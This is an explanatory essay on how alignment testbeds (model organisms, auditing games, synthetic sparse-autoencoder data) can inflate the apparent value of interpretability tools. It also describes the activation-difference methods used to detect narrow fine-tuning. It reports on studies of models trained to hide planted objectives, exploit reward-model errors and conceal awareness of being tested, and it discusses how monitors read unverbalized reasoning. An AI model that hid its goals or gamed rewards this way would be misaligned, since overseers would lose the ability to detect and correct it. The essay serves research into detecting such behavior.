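# Why alignment testbeds favor the methods their designers had in mind

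## What a testbed measures and how a method's advantage is counted

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Much of the work is building tools to inspect large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. These tools are used to look for signs of deception, search for undisclosed objectives, or try to explain odd answers. Researchers compare them on testbeds, which are sets of models, data and scoring rules built so that the right answer is known before any tool runs. Elaborate tools have often won on testbeds and then failed to beat simple methods on realistic tasks. Understanding how that can happen requires knowing exactly what a testbed score is and what researchers subtract from it.

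### No answer key for ordinary models

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a language model that replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB. This is a natural behavior, meaning it arose from the model's ordinary training and wasn't planted for a test. The true causes of a model's behavior are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation directly. In this case, an automated investigator edited the prompt and ran the model again. The sine waves came back in other MATLAB requests but never in requests for R or JavaScript, which suggests a habit tied to MATLAB. This approach works when an edit can isolate the suspected cause.

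Often no such edit exists. AI companies publish a report called a system card when they release a new model. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 cards, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internals to investigate questions such as whether the model recognized a test without saying so in writing. Karvonen and colleagues point out that no other method can check the answers to such questions, and Anthropic mostly hedges in the cards about how far to trust the tools.

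Lie detectors for AI have the same problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) observe that evaluating such a detector requires examples that can be confidently labeled honest or deceptive. The most important label is strategic deception, which depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. A stick insect fools predators without intending to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may be producing a trained reflex, and a model that lies inside a fictional scenario may only be playing the part set out in the prompt. Smith and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the examples needed to evaluate these detectors.

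So researchers build a substitute. Karvonen and colleagues defend using a proxy with questions of the same form as the real ones but answers that researchers can check. They accept that a good score on the proxy has little value in itself, since anyone with access to the model could run the experiment instead. They hope that a tool that does well on the proxy deserves more trust where nobody can check the answers. How much more trust it deserves depends on how closely the proxy resembles the real case.

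### Planting the answer in a model

One widely used proxy is the model organism, a language model that researchers deliberately train to show a chosen behavior, called the planted behavior or quirk, so that they can test whether tools find it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for other animals. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) made an early case for using such models in alignment, arguing that researchers could use them to find out which techniques catch deception "when we know it exists".

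Builders normally take a finished model and train it further on data concentrated on one behavior or subject, which is called narrow fine-tuning. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used two common forms of it to make 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Some of the models were made by transcript distillation, which here meant training on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behavior. The rest were made by synthetic document fine-tuning, which uses generated documents that describe a behavior or a false fact instead of demonstrating it. *AuditBench* used 40,000 documents for each behavior, all about fictional evaluations in which the behavior had turned up. A further round of training then taught all the models not to disclose the behavior when asked. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues,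 2025) found that models trained on synthetic documents often, but not always, come to believe what the documents state.

In an auditing game, investigators try to discover a behavior that someone else planted in a model organism. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one. Researchers taught the model Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the automatic graders that score a chatbot's replies during training, make 52 particular errors. One supposed error was to give high marks to any recipe containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these errors and never to reveal why. Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model, and three found its objective. The researchers could grade the teams only because they already knew the objective.

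Rating a tool this way assumes that the organisms resemble deployed models closely enough for the findings to carry over, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) spell out in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, call a quirk a "simplified proxy" for undesired behavior that emerges naturally, so whether the findings carry over depends on what the simplification leaves out.

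### The tools under comparison

A black-box tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Examples include asking the model questions and forcing the opening words of its reply. A white-box tool reads or changes the model's internal activations or its weights, which are the numbers set during training. An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token position. Layers are the model's successive stages of processing, and a token is a word or piece of a word.

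The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to get a ranking of likely next words at that point in the computation. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs to change what it writes. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of it. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested such oracles on auditing games, among other tasks. A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that researchers train on activations to detect a labeled concept, such as whether a sentence is about basketball.

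With a model organism there is one more thing to read, because the builders usually still have the model they started from. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on the same text and subtract:

activation difference = (activation of the fine-tuned model) − (activation of the original model)

They take the difference at the same layer and the same token position. Logit lens, steering and activation oracles all work on this difference as well as on a plain activation.

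The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs a little more explanation. Many researchers suppose that a model represents concepts, which they call features, as directions in the space of activations, and that it has many more features than the space has dimensions. On this view an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions out of a very long list:

x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c_N f_N, with almost all of the strengths c equal to zero.

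An SAE is a network trained to undo this sum. It rewrites x as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training minimizes the squared error of the rewritten activation plus, in the standard version, a penalty on the total strength of the directions used. Ideally, the learned directions match the model's own features and a person can name each one. But nobody has a list of the model's own features to compare them with. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) give this lack of ground truth as the reason the evidence for SAEs is so hard to judge.

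### Inventing the activations

Researchers therefore often test SAEs on a testbed that contains no language model. They choose the feature directions themselves, add them up at random strengths using the formula above, and give the SAE these sums in place of activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used up to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and included some of the ways real concepts are related. Certain features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general one does, just as every golden retriever is a dog.

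The SAE is then scored by pairing the directions it learned with the true ones and measuring how nearly parallel each pair is. One can also check whether a learned feature activates on the same samples as its true partner. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that this kind of quality score can be computed only on synthetic models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their own benchmark as a lower bound. An SAE design that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. A pass is less informative than a failure, because the data satisfy the assumption on which SAEs rest.

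### Score minus baseline

A method's score means little without a comparison. A tool that finds the planted behavior in 80% of models is impressive if a plain conversation finds it in 10%, but a waste of effort if a plain conversation finds it in 85%. Researchers therefore compare a new method with a simpler one, called the baseline, and the measured advantage is the new method's score minus the baseline's. When the method is a tool used by an investigator, whether a person or an AI agent, this advantage is usually called uplift, which is the investigator's score with the tool minus the same investigator's score without it.

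*AuditBench*, for example, uses an AI agent as the investigator. The agent converses with the target model and then makes ten guesses at its hidden behavior. A run succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each model and each tool. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only ordinary chat and in 22.3% with a form of steering meant to make the target more honest, so the uplift from that tool was −13.2 percentage points.

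Everything turns on which baseline goes into the subtraction. In Anthropic's auditing game the quickest team won with an SAE. They gave the model a phrase about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, looked through the features that became active, and arrived at the training documents about reward-model errors. At first this looked like the extraction of knowledge that the model was withholding. Anthropic later ran the same phrase through semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and never touches the model, and it surfaced the incriminating documents equally well. For that step the SAE's advantage over a search engine was nil. (It was not nil everywhere. When the starting point was a chocolate omelette recipe, search returned only more recipes, while the SAE still turned up features about reward-model errors.)

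Kantamneni and colleagues devised a stricter way to count a method's advantage, which they call the quiver of arrows. For each of 113 classification tasks, they took five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, chose the one that scored best on one portion of the data, and recorded its score on another. Then they added a probe built on SAE features to the set and repeated the process. The change in the recorded score is what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available. Few comparisons are this careful. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most case studies in system cards do not report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is generally impossible to tell how much the tool added.

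### Where the gap comes from

A few symbols help to separate the ways in which a testbed can mislead. Let m be the method, b the baseline its authors report, and b* the best simple baseline they could have used. Let T be the testbed and R the realistic task that people care about, and write S_T(m) for the score of m on T, and so on. The apparent advantage is S_T(m) − S_T(b). The real advantage is S_R(m) − S_R(b*). Subtract the real advantage from the apparent one, add and take away S_T(b*), and the gap between them is

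[S_T(m) − S_R(m)] − [S_T(b*) − S_R(b*)] + [S_T(b*) − S_T(b)]

This equation is an algebraic identity, not a finding from the literature. The bracket containing m is how much better the method does on the testbed than in reality. The bracket subtracted from it is the same quantity for the best simple baseline, b*. If the testbed is easier than reality by the same amount for both, the two brackets cancel. Any remaining difference comes from structure in the testbed that helps m more than b*. The last bracket, which compares b* with b on the testbed, is how much using a weak baseline adds to the method's measured advantage.

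The following scores are invented:

| | Testbed T | Realistic task R |
|---|---|---|
| Method m | 80 | 50 |
| Reported baseline b | 40 | (not needed) |
| Best simple baseline b* | 60 | 50 |

The reported advantage of m on the testbed T would be 80 − 40 = 40 points. On the realistic task the advantage is 50 − 50 = 0. The gap of 40 splits into 30 − 10 + 20: m loses 30 points on leaving the testbed, the best simple baseline b* loses only 10, and the reported baseline scores 20 points less than b* on the testbed. If a referee insists that b* be run on T, the reported advantage falls to 20, which is fairer but still 20 points too high. No choice of baseline removes the part of the gap that comes from the structure of the testbed. If nobody runs b* on T, the gap is still 40 points, but there is no way to tell how much of it comes from the testbed and how much from the weak baseline.

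The structural part can also be negative, in which case the testbed hides some of a tool's value. Readers usually can't fill in the formula from published results, because it needs scores on a common scale, and the success rate of an agent with ten guesses is not on the same scale as accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The formula is mainly useful for distinguishing the possible explanations when an advantage disappears. For example, Karvonen and colleagues took three white-box tools that had given uplift on fine-tuned models and found no uplift on natural behavior. The formula also describes only one testbed at a time, and researchers who choose which testbeds to report inflate the advantage further.

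## Three views of what a win on a testbed shows

Suppose a tool that reads activations finds more planted behaviors than an investigator who can only chat with the model, but then does no better than chat on a realistic task. There are three common explanations. The artifact view is that the tool won on the testbed because the builders planted the kind of signal it reads. The hurdle view is that a win only shows that the tool meets a minimum standard, and that a testbed's most useful results are the failures. The last-resort view is that the realistic task, rather than the testbed, was misleading, because somebody could check its answer and so simple methods could solve it, whereas the tool is meant for tasks whose answers nobody can check.

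Researchers often combine these positions. Szablewski and colleagues make much of the case for the artifact view but still recommend building better testbeds. Karvonen and colleagues state the main premise of the last-resort view but draw a conclusion its supporters would not welcome.

### The artifact view

A tool that reads activations can succeed only if the activations contain some trace of the behavior, and narrow fine-tuning readily leaves one. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can do slightly better on all of them by always favoring baking, even in text that doesn't mention food. Minder and colleagues describe such a constant bias in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where simple tools could detect it from the model's activations on random web text. Ordinary chat training covers many subjects, so no single bias would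 help with all of them. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned organisms may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues also tried mixing unrelated text into the training data. This removed most of the lean, but they could not be sure that no other problem remained, since builders can remove only the artifacts they have noticed.

Szablewski and colleagues argue that scores on organisms carry over to other models only if training does not "embed quirks in an unrealistically easy-to-interpret form". They add that there are many ways to give a model the same quirk, and each organism is a sample of just one. The behaviors in *AuditBench* are varied, but they came from only two recipes, and adding more behaviors won't help if a tool's score depends heavily on the recipe. Szablewski and colleagues found large differences between recipes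 even among models that showed a quirk about equally often, and they call organisms from a single recipe "weak proxies" for progress in interpretability. They also note that the tools generally did best when they could compare the organism with the model it came from. Many deployed models have no natural counterpart for such a comparison.

A testbed can favor its designers' methods without anyone cheating. The people who build organisms and the people who build tools often share an idea of what a behavior looks like inside a model, for example a concept that is active where it doesn't belong. Someone comparing tools also has little use for organisms on which every tool scores zero, and might reasonably discard them as failed or too hard. The remaining organisms would then be ones that at least one tool can read.

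The artifact view applies mostly to the size of a tool's advantage over chat. Two white-box tools that read the same trace both benefit from it, so a comparison between them may still hold even if the advantage of each over chat does not. The view also needs evidence that natural behaviors leave no readable trace, which doesn't follow from showing that planted ones do. A model that learned to flatter through ordinary training might also carry a trace of that tendency that the same tools could detect.

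### The hurdle view

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their synthetic benchmark a lower bound, by which they mean a minimum test of competence. A design that can recover features from a real model, where the features may not be directions at all, should have no trouble with the clean data. The term can confuse because a design's score on clean data is closer to a ceiling on how well it will do with a real model.

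The same reasoning applies to model organisms. Auditing a small model with one planted rule is easier than auditing a deployed chatbot, so a tool that can't beat plain questioning on the small model is probably not ready for the chatbot. Failures are therefore more informative than wins, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 of every 100 new tools work on realistic tasks. Of the tools that work, 95% win on the testbed. Because the testbed is easy, 60% of the tools that don't work also win.

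| Out of 100 tools | Win on the testbed | Lose on the testbed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 that work on realistic tasks | 19 | 1 |
| 80 that do not | 48 | 32 |

Before the test, a tool had a 20% chance of being a working one. After a win the chance is 19 in 67, or about 28%. After a loss it is 1 in 33, or about 3%. Someone can accept the artifact view, which amounts to saying that a non-working tool's 60% chance of winning is high, and still find the testbed worth running because a loss is informative. But as that 60% approaches a working tool's 95%, a loss also becomes uninformative, because both kinds of tool lose at nearly the same low rate.

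Wins can also mislead in more ways than failures. A researcher who keeps adjusting prompts and settings until a tool succeeds on a few examples may end up with a method that works only on those examples. Researchers don't tune a tool this way to make it fail, but a failure can still have a mundane explanation, such as a badly trained tool or an investigator who doesn't know how to use it. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each of their tools, without producing any uplift. They still list poor elicitation, meaning that nobody has yet found the right way to use the tools, as a possible reason for their null result. The 95% in the table is therefore an assumption that researchers have to justify by showing that the tool got a fair trial.

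Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think a testbed can be more than a filter. They argue that scores on real language models vary too much between training runs to reveal small improvements in SAE design, and that nobody can tell why an SAE scores badly on a real model without knowing the true features. On synthetic data, a researcher can see which features the SAE missed and change one property of the data at a time to find the cause. They also argue that performance on their benchmark carries over to real models, because the benchmark reproduces several patterns already seen in those models. For example, some designs learn better features but reconstruct the activations less accurately. If they are right, the benchmark provides more than a lower bound, because wins on it are informative too. But reproducing patterns that were known before the benchmark existed is weaker evidence than correctly predicting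 new ones.

A broader argument for testbeds is that they give researchers faster feedback. Without a known answer, a researcher can spend months interpreting a model's activations and have no quick way to tell whether the interpretation adds anything to what the model's outputs already showed. Scoring a method on a model organism lets the researcher catch mistakes early. Variety may also make up for some lack of realism. Each organism is artificial in its own way, so a tool that succeeds on hundreds of very different ones is unlikely to depend on the oddities of any single one. This works only if the oddities differ, and if the builders made all the organisms by narrow fine-tuning, the organisms may share the most important one.

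A serious objection to treating such scores like scores on capability benchmarks is that a higher score may not mean better tools. A model that solves more of a set of math problems has at least become better at those problems, so AI developers can get quite far by trying to raise the score. A benchmark for interpretability needs a model whose inner workings the builder already knows. If the builder trains the model realistically, nobody knows whether it learned the intended mechanism. If the builder forces a particular mechanism into it, both the training and the mechanism may be unnatural. A rising score might reflect better tools or a better fit to whatever the builder forced in, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. They still need the usual controls and have to rule out other explanations as they try to raise it.

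Auditing games partly avoid this dilemma because they concern what a model does rather than how it does it. A builder can talk to an organism to confirm that it flatters people. But the dilemma applies again when someone asks why the model flattered a particular user, which is closer to what people ask about deployed models.

### The last-resort view

If a realistic task has an answer key, somebody found the answer without the tool being tested, often by a method as simple as editing a prompt. These tasks are therefore disproportionately ones that simple methods can handle, and a comparison restricted to them leaves out the questions people built the elaborate tools to answer.

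Builders of model organisms have to confirm that a planted behavior took hold, and they normally do so by observing it in the model's outputs. They can't easily verify a behavior that a model hides in every situation they can create, so testbeds contain few models of that kind. This favors black-box tools, because every organism has already shown its planted behavior in some situation. A model that concealed its aims competently would be much harder to expose by questioning. White-box tools might lose less of their effectiveness on such a model, but that depends on whether they read something other than the visible behavior.

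If this is right, the 95% in the table is badly wrong for tests on checkable tasks. Suppose the baseline leaves so little room for improvement on these tasks that a useful tool beats it only 30% of the time, while a useless tool beats it 10% of the time. Of 20 useful tools, 14 would lose, and of 80 useless ones, 72 would lose. A losing tool would still have a 14 in 86 chance of being useful, or about 16%, only slightly lower than the 20% chance it had before the test.

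The argument is stronger if reading what models write is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term project of fully explaining neural networks and toward work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey adds that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

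The tools that have made the most progress turn activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, although the descriptions did become more informative as training went on. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't mention it.

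According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this type in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main defense. This is roughly what we would expect if the last-resort view is right. A backup monitor can score worse than the main one and still be worth running if it catches some cases the main one misses, which a comparison of average scores would hide. But we can't conclude that a tool catches such cases just because a company uses it. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is similarly ambiguous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their case studies with other methods, including varying the prompt, which makes the findings more credible but also means that other checks were available in these cases.

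Some defenders argue that the tools are for generating hypotheses, which a person can then test by other means. On this view, testing whether a tool can tell a true explanation from a false one would fail to measure most of its value. Karvonen and colleagues looked for that value in four published examples from the work on natural language autoencoders. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. Three of the four people who wrote the paper also worked on the autoencoders, so they are unlikely to be hostile critics. Still, a model would not always investigate the right guess first, and a tool that moved that guess to the top of a long list would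 save time, though four examples are too few to show how often that happens.

Karvonen and colleagues offer their test only as a proxy for cases that nobody can check, but they regard failure on it as a bad sign for those cases. If a tool can't help explain a behavior whose cause can be found with a few prompt edits, there is little reason to expect it to do better when the cause is more obscure. Their design also weakens the claim that checkable tasks automatically favor simple methods. The evaluators found the answers by editing prompts, but the baseline could only read the transcript, so a tool could have had plenty of room to help.

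Karvonen and colleagues see some overlap between what prompt edits can test and what people use the tools for, because many of their cases depend on how the model represents its input internally, such as how it interprets an ambiguous sentence. But they had to exclude steering and other interventions because these come too close to running the experiment itself, so the null result doesn't cover those methods.

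The last-resort view could become impossible to refute. If losses on checkable tasks don't count, and nobody can score the other tasks, then no result could count against the tools. Anyone who holds this view should say in advance which checkable tasks are close enough to the real ones for a loss to matter.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts, including how planting a behavior changes a model. The artifact view is right only if narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace that ordinary training does not, and the tools depend on that trace. If tools did just as well on organisms whose builders had worked the behavior into a model's normal training, the view would be hard to defend.

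Synthetic data raises a similar question because its features are clean, while real activations may be much messier. The hurdle view can still hold in that case, since a design that fails on clean data would be unlikely to work on real activations. But the further claim that designs which do well on synthetic data also do well on real models might be wrong.

Two more questions are how far researchers favor the tasks and metrics on which their method does well, and which baselines they leave out. If a method's advantage disappears when someone tries a stronger baseline on the same testbed, that advantage wasn't evidence about planted signals, so it shouldn't count in favor of the artifact view.

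The artifact and last-resort views are easiest to confuse on natural behavior, because a tool's advantage should shrink there on either view. On the artifact view, the tool gets worse because the planted signal is gone, whereas on the last-resort view, the simple method gets better because the evaluators could only use behaviors that simple methods can explain. Looking at each method's score separately would help show which has happened, as would checking whether the tool's output contains the cause.

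Better testbed design might make a win more informative. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms made with many recipes while holding constant how often the models show the quirk. If scores on such a testbed predicted how well tools work on natural behavior, a win would be some evidence that a tool works there too. But testbeds would remain useful mainly for ruling tools out if each repair only exposed another artifact.

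## How narrow fine-tuning writes a planted behavior into the activations

The most direct evidence for the artifact view comes from Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which recovers the topic of a model's fine-tuning from its activations on unrelated text.

### Averaging over unrelated text

ADL needs the organism, the model its builders started from, and a collection of ordinary web text. Minder and colleagues take the activation difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens of 10,000 texts, and average it separately at each position. Writing h(xᵢ, j) for the activation at position j of text xᵢ, the average difference is

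δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_fine-tuned(xᵢ, j) − h_original(xᵢ, j)], with N = 10,000 and five values of j.

To see why averaging helps, suppose that the difference on any one text is c + eᵢ, where c is a constant shift that appears on every text and eᵢ is a change specific to text i. The average is then c plus the average of the eᵢ. If the specific changes are independent and have no common direction, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In this invented example the constant shift has length 1 and the specific changes are ten times as large:

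| Texts averaged | Constant shift | Typical remainder of the specific changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

On a single text the shift is buried. After 10,000 texts it is ten times as large as what remains of everything else.

The same arithmetic limits what ADL can find. A change of length 10 that appears on one text in a thousand adds 0.01 to the average, far below the remainder of 0.1. So ADL is suited to changes that fine-tuning spreads over all inputs and should mostly miss a behavior confined to a rare trigger. The average is also the same for a weak shift on every text as for a shift ten times as strong on a tenth of them.

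### Turning the shift into words

The five average differences are vectors, so Minder and colleagues decoded them with the logit lens and with Patchscope, a related technique that worked better. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researchers replaced the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference. The pattern encourages the model to name whatever that activation represents, so its most likely next tokens are a rough translation of the average difference. The words in the prompt affect the result, so the researchers used three prompts and kept only tokens that ranked high with all of them.

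They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding the difference at every token position while it answers 20 ordinary requests. They set the strength to about the largest value at which the answers stay coherent. One request was for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences replied with something about cat coffee, and Patchscope's top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A model trained on false baking tips began what looked like a document about a cake-baking method. The steered text resembled the training documents in both format and subject.

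At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. A language model given the true objective graded the tokens, and some graders counted more tokens as relevant than others. But with all three graders that Minder and colleagues tried, the activation difference gave many more relevant tokens than the average activations of either model alone.

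Later variants show how much the results depend on the decoding method. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that some words, such as "book" and "song", appeared regardless of what the model had been fine-tuned on, so a reader has to compare the output with that from other fine-tuned models. The logit lens also decodes a direction from a middle layer as if it were already in the form used at the final layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) instead estimates how the shift would change the final layer and decodes that change.

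### What the lens adds for an investigator

A list of suggestive tokens is easy to over-interpret, so Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent that didn't know the objective. They used 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The agent, based on GPT-5, saw the decoded tokens and the steered answers, and could then put up to five questions to both the organism and the original model. Competing agents could put up to 50 questions to both models, but saw only unsteered answers to the same 20 requests. Another language model graded each agent's description of the objective from 1 to 5, and the researchers ran each agent five times.

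| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 means roughly that the agent identified the broad objective, and a 4 that it also found specific details. The claim that ADL makes an agent more than twice as good at the broad objective and over 30 times better at details is based on these grades. The second ratio is fragile because it divides by a success rate of only 1%. One organism out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% presumably counts individual runs, which would make it one or two successes out of 165. In a single run with a weaker agent, GPT-5-chat, the figures were 97% against 12% for the broad objective and 60% against 6% for details, so the advantage on details was tenfold, which is still large.

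The grades meant different things for different types of organism:

| Type of organism | Number | Enough for a 2 | Needed for a 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, from synthetic documents | 20 | The rough topic | Over 75% of the key facts in general form and at least 25% exactly | A grade of 3 in a published example about cake baking |
| Emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad advice causes wider misbehavior | 6 | The topic, or that the advice is peculiar | The topic, and that the training is unsafe and may misalign the model | With no questions, ADL reliably exposed bad training data or odd behavior in 3 of 6 |
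| Subliminal learning, where number sequences instill a love of cats | 1 | Any animal-related word | A love of a specific animal | With no questions, ADL revealed the love of cats |
| Taboo, where the model gives hints about a secret word | 6 | A guess close to the word | Both the game and the word | Prompting alone did very well, since the models talk openly about the game |

A score of 2 is a low bar, since by the rubric's own example an agent could earn it by answering "business strategy" when the documents were about productivity at Mercedes. Synthetic document fine-tuning on five sets of false facts produced 20 of the 33 organisms, so the averages mostly reflect that method. On the taboo models, where the behavior is easy to see in conversation, ADL had much less to add.

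### One subject in every example

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. A model trained only on cake documents could lower its loss by expecting baking words everywhere, because it never trains on text about anything else. A constant shift in its activations therefore works about as well as learning to expect those words only when the text is about baking. Minder and colleagues regard the shift as a form of overfitting, in which the model learns something true of its training documents but not of text in general.

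If so, the shift should help on the fine-tuning documents and hurt on ordinary text. To check, Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same text and replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P picks out the component along δ̄, and I − P leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Removing the shift had these effects on organisms trained on false facts:

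| Model | Loss on fine-tuning documents | Loss on unrelated web text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Rose | Fell |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Rose | Fell |
| Gemma 3 1B | Rose | Rose, but less |

Doing the same with random directions changed the loss very little. So the shift helps the models predict their fine-tuning documents, and it makes two of the three models worse at predicting other text, as overfitting would. Gemma is the exception. Minder and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed Gemma so much that its later computation came to depend on the replaced component, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

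When the researchers removed the components along the five average differences at every step of fine-tuning, the trace shrank only modestly. This suggests that training can express the same bias in other ways, and that the problem lies in the data rather than in one particular direction. The type of fine-tuning doesn't explain the trace either. Most of the organisms were made with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but training all the weights produced a slightly stronger trace.

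The explanation also predicts that training on many subjects should leave no such shift. Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models and found no clear trace, except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader counted seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including one meaning "under the circumstance". This is weaker evidence than it looks because chat training has no single subject, so a method that searches for subject words might find nothing even if the activations had changed systematically.

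A more convincing test compared the effect of the narrow fine-tuning with that of chat training. For ten model organisms trained on false facts, the researchers subtracted the pretrained model's activations instead of the chat model's. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, yet the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. The narrow fine-tuning dominated what ADL detected, even though it was a small addition at the end of training.

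Between these extremes are models that other researchers had adapted to answer questions about food, biomedical or satellite images. Each dataset covers one field, but its examples vary more than the synthetic documents do. The trace was almost absent in these models, although an agent that used ADL and asked no questions still did better than one that asked 50 questions without ADL. The size of the trace therefore seems to depend on how similar the training examples are to one another. That could help explain why the tools tested by Karvonen and colleagues gave no uplift on natural behavior, though their result has other possible causes.

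### Diluting the training data

If uniform data causes the shift, adding unrelated text should reduce it, because predicting cake everywhere would then increase the model's loss. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding 4,000 samples, a tenth of the number of synthetic documents, weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, no agent reached an average grade of 2. With twice as much web text as synthetic documents, steering barely moved the answers toward the training data, though a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

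Adding web text also weakened belief in the planted facts, which the researchers measured with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a choice between true and false accounts. The problem was clearest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest addition of web text reduced the trace to baseline but also lowered belief in the false facts. An organism like that may be hard to read partly because there is less planted behavior to find. In Qwen and Gemma the belief scores fell much less, so dilution removed more of the trace than of the behavior. Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened both.

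The emergent-misalignment organisms better indicate that the trace can weaken without a similar drop in the behavior. Minder and colleagues retrained them with ordinary chat data mixed in, and the models still gave misaligned answers at only slightly lower rates. The trace weakened but didn't disappear, and agents with ADL still scored higher than agents that had 50 questions without it.

Mixing in a lot of unrelated text does not necessarily make an organism realistic. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) found that mixing had hidden part of the trace from ADL without removing it. Their tool, which Minder also worked on, compares the two models' output scores for every possible next token on ordinary web text. At each position it picks out the tokens whose scores fine-tuning has raised most, then counts which tokens appear most often. Across the whole range, from no added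 text to twice as much web text as fine-tuning data, the tool found more relevant tokens than ADL, and the agent got higher grades with it. ADL needs a strong signal in the average, whereas counting can detect small but frequent increases in the scores of words that the model would still almost never write.

Kocher and colleagues also found traces of how the builders had made the documents. In a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group of raised tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings of the synthetic documents. Mixing web text into the training data makes its subject matter less uniform, but every synthetic document still has those headings. Szablewski and colleagues found that such mixing does not reliably make their own model organisms harder to read.

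### Tools that never see the original model

These results show that the planted behavior in a narrowly fine-tuned organism is easy to identify for someone who can subtract the original model's activations. The pretrained version worked nearly as well as the chat version, so the exact predecessor isn't necessary. Developers usually have earlier versions of their own models, but an outside auditor may not.

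The evidence is much weaker for the many tools that examine only one model. Minder and colleagues applied Patchscope to the fine-tuned model's average activations without subtracting anything, and found far fewer relevant tokens. An average activation mostly contains what the two models have in common at that position, and subtraction removes it. The one exception was Gemma 3 1B with all its weights trained, where the trace was so strong that they could decode relevant tokens directly from the fine-tuned model.

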